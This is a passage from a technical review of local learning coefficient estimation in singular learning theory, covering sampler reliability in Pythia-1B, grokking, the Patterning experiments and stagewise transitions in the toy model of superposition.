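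Hoogland and colleagues call it quite surprising that the estimator works far from a minimum, and they defend its use there with empirical evidence. Lau and colleagues recovered the right coefficients at the imperfect solutions that SGD found, the estimates for the toy model of superposition looked sensible throughout training, and Hoogland and colleagues' own estimates were stable once localization was strong enough.

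Each of these observations is limited evidence. The deep linear networks had finished training, so they show only that the estimator tolerates a small distance from the minimum. Some of the estimates for the toy model of superposition were negative. A useful measurement must be stable, but a strong Gaussian penalty produces stable numbers whether or not they reflect degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues also restart the random number generator at every checkpoint, so that each chain uses the same batches and noise. They found that this smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.

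The theoretical inverse temperature, nβ = n/log n, forces the sampler to take smaller steps as the dataset grows, until the gradient outweighs the noise and the chain explores too slowly. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced n with the sampler's batch size of 100, which gives an nβ of 21.7. At that setting, an estimate of 100, typical of their two-layer language models, means that the sampled parameters have a loss 4.6 nats (units of loss using natural logarithms) above the checkpoint's. The sampled networks therefore give the correct token a probability about 100 times lower, taking the geometric average. The estimate may still carry information about the checkpoint, but it comes from networks that predict text much worse than the checkpoint does.

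Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that does have a critical point at the current checkpoint. To construct a candidate for this function, Chen and Murfet write the probabilities of text continuations as a large array and decompose it into patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. For pairs of words, a strong mode might be that nouns tend to follow adjectives, and a weak one might be a pattern specific to a single rare word. Discarding the weak modes leaves a simplified version of the language, called an effective distribution.

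Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions about the model's gradients, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below some threshold. The estimates therefore describe the geometry of the effective distribution. A checkpoint that has learned all the strong patterns and few of the weak ones could be close to a minimum for the effective distribution but far from one for real text. The finer scale that a higher nβ probes thus corresponds to finer patterns in the language. This agrees with the one-parameter example, where directions with curvature far below γ/nβ contribute little to the estimate.

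The theorem gives good reason to expect meaningful estimates late in training. It helps less while the model is still learning a strong pattern, because the slope from that pattern remains after the data are simplified. This is also when researchers most want to interpret the curve. The theorem does not identify which effective distribution the estimate describes at a given checkpoint and temperature, so two estimates at the same settings could refer to different simplifications of the data.

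### A sampler test in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues directly measured how far the sampler moves a pretrained language model. They used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and a task in which it must close nested brackets correctly. They had already identified the components responsible for this skill. At each of four checkpoints, from initialization to the end of training, they ran the sampler on five individual components and on the whole model, with two chains for each of the 24 conditions.

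They first defined a region in which the model's predictions stay essentially the same. Inside it, the predictions differ from the checkpoint's by at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half the typical size of its entries.

None of the 48 chains ended inside this region when run with the settings of a standard software package for LLC estimation, with γ = 100 and nβ = 636. After 160 steps at the smaller of two step sizes, the median chain had moved the weights by about three times their typical size. Raising nβ to 1,700 did not change the displacement, because almost all of it came from the added noise. Over 160 steps, noise with variance ε per step moves each weight by about √(160ε), or 0.04 when ε is 0.00001. At the larger step size, the median displacement was nearly seven times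 the typical weight, and the whole model and the larger components diverged.

The gradient was small relative to the noise at each step, but its direction was consistent across steps, so the chains also fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss fell from 1.38 nats to 0.81. The estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the settings. At the smaller step size, its median was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700.

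Ji and colleagues then increased the localization strength, γ. Keeping a chain within 5% of the typical weight requires a γ of about 700,000. With γ at 1 million, all 48 chains stayed inside the region, but the gradient no longer noticeably affected where they went, so they were sampling the Gaussian penalty alone. In the one-parameter formula without a slope, the estimate becomes nβh/(2γ), which is proportional to the curvature h. Summed over directions, it measures the total curvature around the checkpoint instead of counting the directions the data constrain.

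Ji and colleagues encountered a different problem with a much weaker setting, nβ = 1.77 and a γ of at most 0.1, which they had used to survey every component at all 154 checkpoints. When they examined those chains for the final whole model, the average loss had risen from 1.38 to 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. If every checkpoint ends up at roughly the same high loss, the estimate is little more than a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss. Across training, the whole-model estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The correlation weakened considerably after step 2,000, so the estimates did not depend only on the checkpoint's loss. But the estimate would have risen early in training even if the geometry had been irrelevant.

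These chains had not settled either. In 90% of the single-component runs, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps. Averaging over only those steps, rather than the whole run, nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the ranking of components (correlation 0.994). Rankings can therefore be reproducible even when the absolute values are arbitrary, but they may reflect something other than the LLC.

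### How far the Pythia result reaches

The Pythia-1B test used plain SGLD, which Hitchcock and Hoogland had found less reliable than preconditioned sampling, so it does not invalidate LLC estimates for language models in general. In a four-layer language model, they also compared the two samplers on single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Preconditioned sampling gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. The true coefficients for these heads are unknown, so the comparison measures consistency but not accuracy.

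The bracket loss is also unusually likely to produce negative estimates. Pythia learned to predict ordinary text, in which opening another bracket is often a reasonable continuation. The test counted only positions where the next token was a closing bracket, and at 89% of them an opening bracket would also have been legal. A chain could therefore lower the loss by making the model close brackets more readily, without tracking nesting any better. The slope of the loss on ordinary text should be much smaller at the end of training. The negative values cannot be applied to the study of compressibility in Pythia by Urdshals and colleagues, because it used a different loss and a preconditioned sampler.

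The displacement is harder to discount because it hardly depended on the loss. Preconditioning would change it by giving each weight a different amount of noise, and Ji and colleagues did not measure by how much. But preconditioning helps the sampler reach the localized posterior faster and does not by itself make that distribution narrower. With γ = 100, the Gaussian penalty allows a weight that the data do not constrain to spread by 0.1, more than twice the 0.04 that the noise produced in 160 steps. A better sampler would move less in directions that strongly affect the loss and could move further in those that don't.

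The theory requires the sampled loss to be close to the minimum only in the limit of large nβ, so the estimator isn't required to preserve predictions at smaller values, and the 0.02-nat boundary is a choice. But practical values are far from that limit. For an estimate of 1,000 to correspond to an average rise in loss of 0.02 nats, nβ would have to be 50,000, and at such values the slope term becomes a serious problem unless the checkpoint is very close to a minimum.

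Even inside the preserved region, Ji and colleagues found no single number that could serve as the coefficient. The loss there was very nearly quadratic, so they could avoid sampling almost entirely. They estimated the curvatures of all 144 components at every checkpoint, then summed the slope-free part of the one-parameter formula over directions to calculate what an ideal sampler would return. If some directions were clearly constrained and the rest were flat, this sum would rise with nβ until it included all the constrained directions, and then stop changing.

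At fixed localization γ, the count kept growing as nβ increased. Each tenfold increase in nβ multiplied it by about four in the middle of the range, and by 6.7 and then 8.4 at the top. The curvatures form a continuous spread with no gap between constrained and flat directions, so every increase in resolution brings in more directions. The count cannot exceed half the number of parameters, so it must stop growing eventually, but it had not done so over the range tested. An LLC estimate for such a component therefore means little unless nβ and γ are reported with it.

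Comparisons at fixed settings can still be informative. For 18 components at the final checkpoint, doubling or halving nβ or the allowed distance hardly changed their ranking. Larger changes alter what the estimate measures. At low nβ it is close to the sum of all the curvatures, and at high nβ it is closer to a count of constrained directions. The sum fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training and rose again late, and the sum and the count tracked the components' importance for the bracket task differently.

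### Measuring from the checkpoint's own predictions

Ji and colleagues remove the slope by changing the loss. Instead of scoring a perturbed model on the tokens that actually come next, they measure how far its predictions have moved from the checkpoint's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K(u) = average over inputs of Σ p₀(y)·log(p₀(y)/p_u(y))

where u is the change in the parameters, p₀(y) is the probability that the unmodified checkpoint gives to token y, and p_u(y) is the probability after the change. The divergence is zero when the predictions agree and positive otherwise. The checkpoint is thus an exact minimum at every stage of training, the slope g is zero, and the true average of K cannot be negative. The curvature at the checkpoint is the Fisher information.

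With this loss, a chain can still move to parameters where the model behaves quite differently, so Ji and colleagues also reject samples outside the preserved region in their main measurements. The loss doesn't produce a plateau either, since they used it to calculate the growing count. At the final checkpoint, with nβ = 1,000, a more careful sampler passed its convergence checks for every component, but its estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the sum of their curvatures did, with a correlation of 0.997. Measuring the Fisher information would therefore have given nearly the same ranking at that setting without any sampling.

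The new loss also changes what the estimator measures, because the estimate no longer depends on whether the model's predictions are right. Consider a model with one parameter, the log-odds that a coin lands heads, and suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. An untrained model that assigns heads a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693, while the best model has a loss of 0.325. With nβ = 1,000 and weak localization, the ordinary estimator started from the untrained model returns about −368, because the sampler moves straight to the better solution. The divergence-based estimator returns about 0.5 for both the untrained and the trained model, because one parameter controls the prediction in each.

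The ordinary LLC measures how tightly the data constrain a solution, whereas the divergence-based version measures how tightly the model's current behavior constrains its parameters. The divergence-based version can be computed at any checkpoint and may well be more useful for finding the components that produce a behavior. But it does not show which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer given more data. The losses used by the two versions differ only by a constant when the checkpoint's predictions exactly match the true distribution, which some toy models can approach but no language model achieves.

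## Choosing between solutions that fit the same training set

An LLC estimate would be especially useful if it could distinguish between solutions that have the same training loss. A large network can usually fit its training set in many ways, some of which work much better on new examples than others. The claim is that solutions with a lower LLC generalize better and that training tends toward them. The free energy formula supports this for a Bayesian learner, but for SGD the claim is empirical, and most of the evidence comes from small networks trained for many epochs.

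### Modular addition

Grokking is the clearest case of two solutions that fit the same training set. In the original setup, which *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces, a small transformer trains on addition modulo 97 using half of the 9,409 possible pairs and is tested on the other half. *Exploring Grokking* (2024) describes a run on only 30% of the pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 200 steps, but test accuracy rose sharply only around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100.

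*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* follows the LLC estimate through this transition. Two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units trained for 100,000 epochs on 40% of the pairs modulo 53, about 1,120 examples. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate rose, then fell while test accuracy climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The sampler used only training examples, so the estimate reflected a difference between the two solutions that training accuracy did not show. Smaller experiments in 2023 had already found that an estimate computed on training data follows the test loss.

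The same study also tracked a simpler measure, the sum of the loss's curvatures over all directions, which takes much less compute to estimate. This sum peaked and fell together with the LLC estimate until grokking was over, so it would have given the same signal during the transition. After that, the sum rose again while the LLC estimate kept falling.

Other experiments from 2023 compared networks that had learned addition with networks trained on a random symmetric table of answers, which they could only memorize. The learning-coefficient estimates grew linearly with the modulus p for addition and roughly as p² for the random tables. The number of pairs to memorize also grows as p², so each memorized pair added about the same amount to the estimate. The estimates fit these growth rates best for moduli up to 25, where 80% of the table is at most 500 examples.

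The theory for the quadratic networks in *A Basin-Selection Perspective* does not yet explain the measured fall. It puts the coefficient of the memorizing solution between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, where K is the number of hidden units, and that of a typical generalizing solution at K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing solution would have a coefficient between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the generalizing one about 80,900, which is the reverse of the order the claim requires. The generalizing coefficient would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct hidden units, but it would fall below the upper limit for memorization only if the network used fewer than 344 of the 1,024. The measured estimates suggest that the network did not do this, since they grew in proportion to the number of hidden units even though networks of every width generalized.

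The memorization formula also holds the first layer fixed and counts only directions in the second, while the generalization formula counts directions in both. A memorizing solution in the full network could therefore have a higher coefficient than the formula gives. The claim that grokking moves a network to a lower LLC is based on the measured curves, not on a comparison of the formulas.

Even if the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, this does not determine when SGD will reach it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* treats the timing as a separate question and has no theory for it. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the hypothesis, based on an analogy with chemical reactions, that the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs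 modulo 53, 168 grokked. The trend had the expected direction, but the fit was weak. The rate of a chemical reaction depends on the energy barrier between two states, which cannot be calculated from the energies of the states alone. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barrier to future work.

### Image classifiers

Lau and colleagues tested the claim on a larger network, ResNet18, which they trained to sort the small photos of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives the following numbers of epochs:

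| Setting varied | Range | Steps | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | 307 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 | 205 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | 32 to 2,048 |

Most runs reached a training loss near zero. Among them, higher learning rates, more momentum and smaller batches all came with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues repeated the learning-rate and batch-size runs with momentum and found much the same pattern. The estimates are consistent with researchers' long-held belief that these settings push SGD toward simpler solutions.

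The batch-size runs are hard to interpret because they all used the same number of steps. The networks trained on each image 32 times at a batch size of 16 and 2,048 times at a batch size of 1,024. The lower estimates at small batch sizes might come from noisier gradients, less repetition or both. The learning-rate and momentum runs do not have this problem, since each set used a single batch size.

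The lower estimates in runs with higher learning rates and more momentum may have a different explanation. The runs used cross-entropy loss, as language models do, and its curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident. If a two-class model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, its loss and its curvature with respect to the log-odds are both about 0.01. At a probability of 0.9999, both are about 0.0001. Two losses can look like zero on a graph while differing a hundredfold, and the run with the smaller loss may get a lower estimate because its curvature is smaller. Higher learning rates and more momentum usually speed up training, so this could account for part of the trend. Comparing the runs at the same small but nonzero loss would rule it out.

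Stronger L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the estimates. But the sampler used the loss without the penalty. A heavily regularized network converges where the penalty balances the slope of that loss, so the loss still has a slope there, which always lowers the estimate.

In a further experiment, Lau and colleagues compared ordinary SGD with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to minimize an approximation of the local free energy instead of the loss alone. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on 60,000 images of handwritten digits for 200 epochs, long enough for its training error to fall below one in 10,000. Over 80 repetitions, entropy-SGD found solutions with lower LLC estimates than ordinary SGD did. This is good evidence that the estimator responds to what it is supposed to measure. It also means that ordinary SGD missed solutions with lower estimates,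 so any preference it has for a low LLC is limited.

### Steering which rule a network learns

These results are correlations between the LLC estimate and generalization. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead tried to change which solution a network learns by changing the LLCs of the candidate solutions.

Their main test used small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. One checks the nesting, and the other checks only that the numbers are equal. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because the nesting rule rejects them and the counting rule accepts them.

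Wang and Murfet first measured susceptibilities, which are how much a property of the posterior changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. They used the LLC estimate at a trained network as the property, and measured its susceptibilities in 30 networks that ranged from pure counting to pure nesting. They looked for strings that affected the two kinds of network differently, and two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have either two extra opening parentheses or two extra closing ones, and for much of their length they have closed more than they have opened. Both rules reject both types of string, so both still score perfectly when more of these strings are added to the training data.

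Adding almost-nested strings raised the LLC estimates of the nesting networks and hardly changed those of the counting networks. As the theory predicts, training then favored counting. Networks trained from scratch on the original data classified 31% of the omitted strings correctly on average. With the added strings, the average was 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count.

The almost-equal strings should have raised the LLC estimates for the counting networks. Instead, they lowered the estimates for all the networks, and most for the nesting networks. The difference between the two rules still shifted toward nesting, as intended, and average accuracy on the omitted strings rose to 49.7%. Wang and Murfet suggest that the LLC prediction failed because their changes to the data were too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes.

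This is the strongest evidence that differences in LLC predict which solution SGD finds, but it does not establish that the LLC is the reason. The added strings also change the gradient at every step, and they might make counting easier to learn early in training for reasons unrelated to degeneracy. Wang and Murfet only hypothesize that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favors.

The experiment also shows that training can tend toward the solution with the lower LLC even when that solution generalizes worse, as the counting rule does here if the goal is to check nesting. A lower LLC makes a rule simpler for the learner, but it has no bearing on whether the designer intended that rule.

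In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet also experimented on a language model with 3 million parameters by changing the weight of tokens that complete a phrase from earlier in the text. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the model from forming induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated phrases. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form earlier. These runs reused about 4,000 steps' worth of data for up to 20,000 steps, or five epochs. However, the experiment did not compare solutions with equal loss. Training does little to teach a model a pattern that no longer affects its loss, so the result provides little evidence about selection by the LLC.

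### Why memorization needs a reused training set

The argument from grokking depends on a memorizing solution that fits the training set and fails elsewhere. Training on fresh data would remove that solution. If a network has memorized 40% of the pairs modulo 53 and the next example comes at random from the whole table, there is a 60% chance that it is new, and errors on new pairs move the parameters away from the memorizing solution.

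A network trained on the whole table could still memorize all 2,809 pairs instead of learning to add. The estimates for random tables suggest that addition would have the lower LLC, and SGD might even be more likely to find it for that reason. But both solutions would get every pair right, so accuracy would be the same whichever one SGD found.

The amount of data also determines whether grokking happens at all. According to *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), networks never generalize below a minimum amount of data that depends on the task. The paper also cites an earlier argument that grokking should not occur with infinite data. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain why it occurs at amounts in between. Early in training, a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. They prove that in this phase, no model that treats all the numbers alike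 can do well on modular addition unless it has seen a constant fraction of all pairs. Later the features change, and networks that fit the training set with small enough weights can generalize from substantially fewer examples. Generalization should therefore be delayed when the training set is large enough for the later phase but too small for the early one.

Repeating the training data is not enough to delay generalization. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) multiplies the initial weights by different factors while keeping the architecture, regularization and training set (70% of the pairs) the same. Test accuracy lags behind training accuracy when the factor is above about 0.4, but the two rise together when it is lower. Reusing a training set makes a memorizing solution possible, but whether the network stays at that solution for long depends on other choices, such as the scale of the initial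 weights.

This kind of comparison does not arise in single-pass training on fresh data. The model predicts each batch before learning from it, so its average loss on new batches is already a test loss. Two models with the same average loss on new batches therefore also have the same loss, up to sampling noise, on held-out text from the same source.

In the parentheses task, by contrast, both rules are right on every string the training distribution can produce. Both are therefore minima of the population loss, and an endless supply of new strings would not rule out either. This makes *Patterning* a better model for single-pass training than grokking is. The claim that could carry over is that, among rules that agree on the training distribution, training is more likely to produce the one with the lower LLC. Whether that rule does better outside that distribution depends on the new data.

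### The equal-loss condition

Two solutions rarely have exactly the same loss on real text, and with a dataset as large as a language model's, even a small difference in loss can outweigh a large difference in LLC in the free energy formula. Lau and colleagues trained language models with 3.4 million parameters for one epoch on 5 million contexts of 1,024 tokens each. Counting each context as one example, a difference of 0.001 nats per token adds up to about 5.1 million nats over the dataset. The formula multiplies the LLC only by log n, which is about 15 here, so the LLCs would have to differ by about 330,000 to offset this. Hoogland and colleagues obtained LLC estimates of around 100 for similar models. If the posterior determined which solution training reached, the LLC would matter only between models with almost exactly equal losses.

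The condition also rules out comparisons between checkpoints of the same run. In the Pythia models, LLC estimates rise over training while test loss falls, so a lower estimate early in training does not mean that the model generalizes better. The rise is consistent with the theory, which favors a more complex solution once there is enough data to justify it. In grokking, the estimate falls as the network improves because the network had already fitted its training set.

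LLC estimates also cannot be compared across different architectures. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes an experiment with a sine-shaped function that used a wide ReLU network as the memorizing model and a linear model built from sine waves as the generalizing one. The memorizing network had the lower LLC estimate because it had far more redundant parameters.

A valid comparison therefore holds the architecture, data distribution, sampler settings and loss constant. When language models train for many epochs on a small corpus, or during fine-tuning, researchers can match the training loss and ask, as in the toy models, whether the model with the lower estimated learning coefficient has the lower loss on held-out text. For single-pass models, they would have to match the held-out loss and look for differences elsewhere, such as on other kinds of text or on tasks where two learned rules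 give different answers. Runs that differ only in random seed or data order would be natural candidates for comparison.

The losses would have to match closely. At settings where the learning-coefficient estimate mostly follows the checkpoint's loss, as in Ji and colleagues' survey of Pythia-1B, a small difference in loss could easily be mistaken for a difference in degeneracy.

### Memorization in single-pass pretraining

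The argument from grokking may still apply to duplicated passages, because the model trains on them repeatedly within a single pass. It could reach the same low loss on such a passage by recalling the text or by using patterns that also help with other text, and the LLC might distinguish these two solutions.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) also report delayed generalization in ordinary pretraining. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model that saw its data about once, using 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test questions from each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a training sample as memorized from the step when its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and recorded when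 the answer to each test question became correct and stayed correct.

Li and colleagues then grouped the samples and questions by these steps and paired groups with similar content. In the mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the matching samples had leveled off. Delays were longer for samples whose loss became low later in training. They call this delayed jump local grokking, because different groups go through it at different times.

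OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of samples had leveled off, the routes that different samples took through the experts became more similar. The average difference between routes correlated with test accuracy in the four areas, with coefficients between −0.93 and −0.98. This is the nearest parallel in pretraining to the falling LLC estimate in grokking, since a measure of complexity falls while the loss on those samples stays constant. The correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they use at most ten checkpoints and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

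The word "memorized" is also misleading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample can become low before the model has seen it. A model that predicts unseen text well has generalized to it, whereas a grokking network at the same stage fails on every kind of example outside its training set. The delay they measure is between predicting mathematical text and answering mathematical questions, which are different tasks. The jumps are also sharp partly because the questions were grouped by the step at which they became correct, so each group's accuracy will rise at that step.

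Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. The fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the pattern comes from pretraining alone, and there is no validation set to compare with the training samples. They trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, then tested grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which is correct. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. From each pair they extracted the phrase that determines which sentence is correct, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", and separated the pairs by whether that phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

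In five of the six grammatical tests that met the criteria, accuracy reached 80% on pairs with seen phrases before it did on the other pairs. The sixth test showed no lag. In the 60-million-parameter model, the lag in the five tests was 100 to 900 steps out of a total of 2,000. Random splits of the same size did not reproduce it.

This design is closer to grokking because both groups test the same skill, but it does not isolate memorization either. Muckatira and colleagues counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have met some of these phrases only after its accuracy had risen. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text probably also contain more common words, and random splits do not control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also point out that a model that has not seen a phrase may still have seen the same rule applied in many other sentences.

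Even if this lag is real, it differs from grokking in the way that matters most for the LLC, because the models' overall loss was falling throughout the 2,000 steps. The checkpoints before and after the lag are therefore not two solutions that fit the data equally well. Li and colleagues hold the loss constant only for selected samples, while the model as a whole continues to improve. Neither group estimated LLCs. A whole-model estimate at those checkpoints would mix any change in how the model handles grammar or mathematics with everything else it was learning.

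## Sudden changes of solution in toy models

The solutions compared in grokking fit the training set equally well. Another claim from toy models is that, while the loss is still falling, a network learns by jumping from one distinct solution to another, and that at each jump the loss falls and the LLC rises. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, reports that researchers observe these jumps in the LLC estimate, and links each one to a new piece of internal structure. The clearest evidence comes from the toy model of superposition, which is simple enough that Chen and colleagues could work out many of its solutions exactly.

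### Six features in two dimensions

The model compresses its six features to two dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. Its output is

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases, which makes 18 parameters. Each column of W can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, one for each feature. When a feature is active, the network scales its arrow by the feature's value, and each output unit responds according to how well its own arrow lines up with the result. Arrows at least 90 degrees apart do not interfere, because ReLU turns negative responses into zero. Only four arrows fit in the plane on those terms. A fifth or sixth feature makes neighboring units respond when they shouldn't, and a negative bias can suppress this only at some cost in accuracy.

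Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the population loss and identified 18 families of points where its gradient is zero. In most of the important ones the arrows form a regular polygon:

| Solution | What the network does | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Stores four features, ignores two | 0.111 | about 5.3 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | Stores five, ignores one | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | Stores five, always outputs 1/12 for the sixth | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
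| Hexagon | Stores all six | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The exact coefficients come from counting the directions in parameter space that leave the loss unchanged. For the hexagon, the only such direction is rotation of the whole figure. The other 17 of the 18 directions raise the loss quadratically and contribute 1/2 each, which gives an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth unit has a negative bias and never activates. Its bias can take any negative value and its arrow can be any sufficiently short vector, which frees three more parameters and lowers the LLC to 7. If the sixth unit instead outputs the average value of its feature, which is 1/12, its bias and arrow are fixed again and the LLC returns to 8.5. In this model, then, a rise in the LLC means that parameters that had no effect on the loss now affect it.

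The sampler's estimates were reasonably close to these values, at 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.9 for the pentagon with a positive bias and 9.0 for the hexagon. Chen and colleagues got them by choosing the step size by hand for each group of solutions and discarding chains that escaped to a lower loss. This requires knowing which solution the network is in.

### When a Bayesian learner changes solution

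The free energy formula also gives the critical sample size at which a Bayesian learner abandons a simple solution for a more accurate one. Let ΔL be the amount by which the accurate solution's loss is lower, and Δλ the amount by which its LLC is higher. The gain in fit and the cost in complexity balance when

n·ΔL = Δλ·log n, or n/log n = Δλ/ΔL

The left side of the second equation grows with n once n is above 3, so a larger ratio Δλ/ΔL means a later change.

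From pentagon to hexagon, Δλ is 1.5 and ΔL is 0.02055. Their ratio, 73, gives a critical size of about 445. But the formula has a bounded remainder that matters at such small n. Chen and colleagues used a Gaussian prior, which gives small weights higher probability density, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon. The prior therefore adds about 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's. This moves the predicted transition to 601, at the lower end of the 600 to 700 range where the sampled posterior shifted.

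This is a success for the theory because the prediction used no quantity fitted to the samples. It is also a demanding test of how far the asymptotic formula holds, and the formula matches the samples only when the prior is included. Below about n = 400, the posterior spreads out so much that many samples do not resemble any known solution, and Chen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison there.

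Sampling also failed at large n. With 4,000 examples, most chains started near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left it, and only one reached the hexagon. The proportion of hexagons in the samples therefore depended mainly on where the chains began. The posterior at n = 4,000 still gives one solution more weight than the other, but even a sampler designed to draw from it did not reach equilibrium.

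### What SGD does instead

To see whether training makes the same jumps, Chen and colleagues started their SGD runs close to a square, which makes a run likely to pass through several high-loss solutions. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, at levels matching the known solutions, and then dropped abruptly. The LLC estimate rose at every drop. They also started 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100, and these runs too spent most of their time at the known loss levels.

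However, at most eight of the runs from 30 random seeds had a jump. These jumps led from one kind of square to another, from a square to a pentagon, or from a pentagon to a pentagon with a positive bias. None led from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the posterior favors the hexagon at 1,000 examples, the size of the training set used for SGD.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the jump has a low probability at each step. The model's definition suggests a more specific obstacle. While the sixth unit is inactive on every input and its arrow is too short to activate any other unit, small changes to its arrow and bias do not change the output on any example. The gradient for these three parameters is then exactly zero on every batch, so neither the average gradient nor the noise in SGD moves them toward the hexagon. The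 freedom to change these parameters without affecting the output also gives the pentagon its low LLC, which is why the posterior favors it.

They therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some sample size. The posterior may also make jumps that SGD does not, and matching jumps need not happen at comparable times. Their free energy calculations supported the hypothesis for all but two of the observed jumps. The calculations were inconclusive for those two, which were between squares with several inactive units, because the critical sample size would be so small.

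The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy. If we ignore the bounded terms, any jump that lowers the loss and raises the LLC has a Bayesian counterpart, provided Δλ/ΔL is large enough for the equation to have a solution. Confirming the hypothesis therefore adds little to the observation that the LLC estimate rose whenever the loss fell, and it doesn't help predict when SGD will jump.

Later work has used the analogy to make predictions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) models an optimizer's path as idealized Bayesian learning and tests the resulting predictions in networks trained the usual way. One is that a training example's influence on the model peaks during a transition. In reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes transitions in which regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) drops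 quickly while the LLC estimate rises quickly.

Reusing data probably did not cause the jumps in the superposition model. The polygons are critical points of the population loss, so a run on fresh data would encounter the same flat regions. The jumps do require the network to stay near one critical point long enough for a solution to be recognizable. A language model learning many things at once may never do this, even if it learns each of them suddenly.

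### The critical sample size in a language model

The equation for the critical sample size can also be applied to a large model, with assumed values. Suppose a language model could replace one solution with another whose loss is lower by 0.01 nats per context and whose LLC is higher by 200. Then n/log n is 20,000 at the critical size, which is about 250,000 contexts. The Pythia models were trained on roughly 146 million contexts. With that much data, the better fit lowers the free energy by about 1.46 million nats, while the higher LLC raises it by 200 × 18.8, or about 3,760. A Bayesian learner would have switched solutions after less than 0.2% of the data.

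A loss difference of 0.01 nats per context, spread over 2,000 tokens, is only five millionths of a nat per token. If the difference were 0.01 nats per token, the critical size would be a few dozen contexts, far too few for an asymptotic formula to be reliable.

So if a large model changes solution late in training, and the differences are about this size, equilibrium theory does not explain the timing. The delay must come from something else, most obviously the time gradient descent needs to find the better solution. This conclusion depends on the assumed values. With the same loss difference, an LLC difference of about 78,000 would put the critical size at 146 million contexts, and nobody knows the true coefficients of a billion-parameter model well enough to rule that out.

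### How often the jump appears

In May 2026 a researcher posted a replication of the superposition experiments on an online forum, using 20 random seeds at a single standard configuration. The replication tracked the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how many dimensions the matrix uses. In a run with a clean jump, the effective rank stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of the seeds behaved this way. If that means 5 of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from roughly 11% to 47%, which is wide but still puts clean jumps in the minority. The proportion is close to what Chen and colleagues found in their 30 seeds, although they used a different starting point and a different criterion.

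When a clean jump in rank did occur, the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate was higher midway through the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the network had begun to represent individual features around step 700, well before the jump, and the estimate tracked the jump rather than this earlier change.

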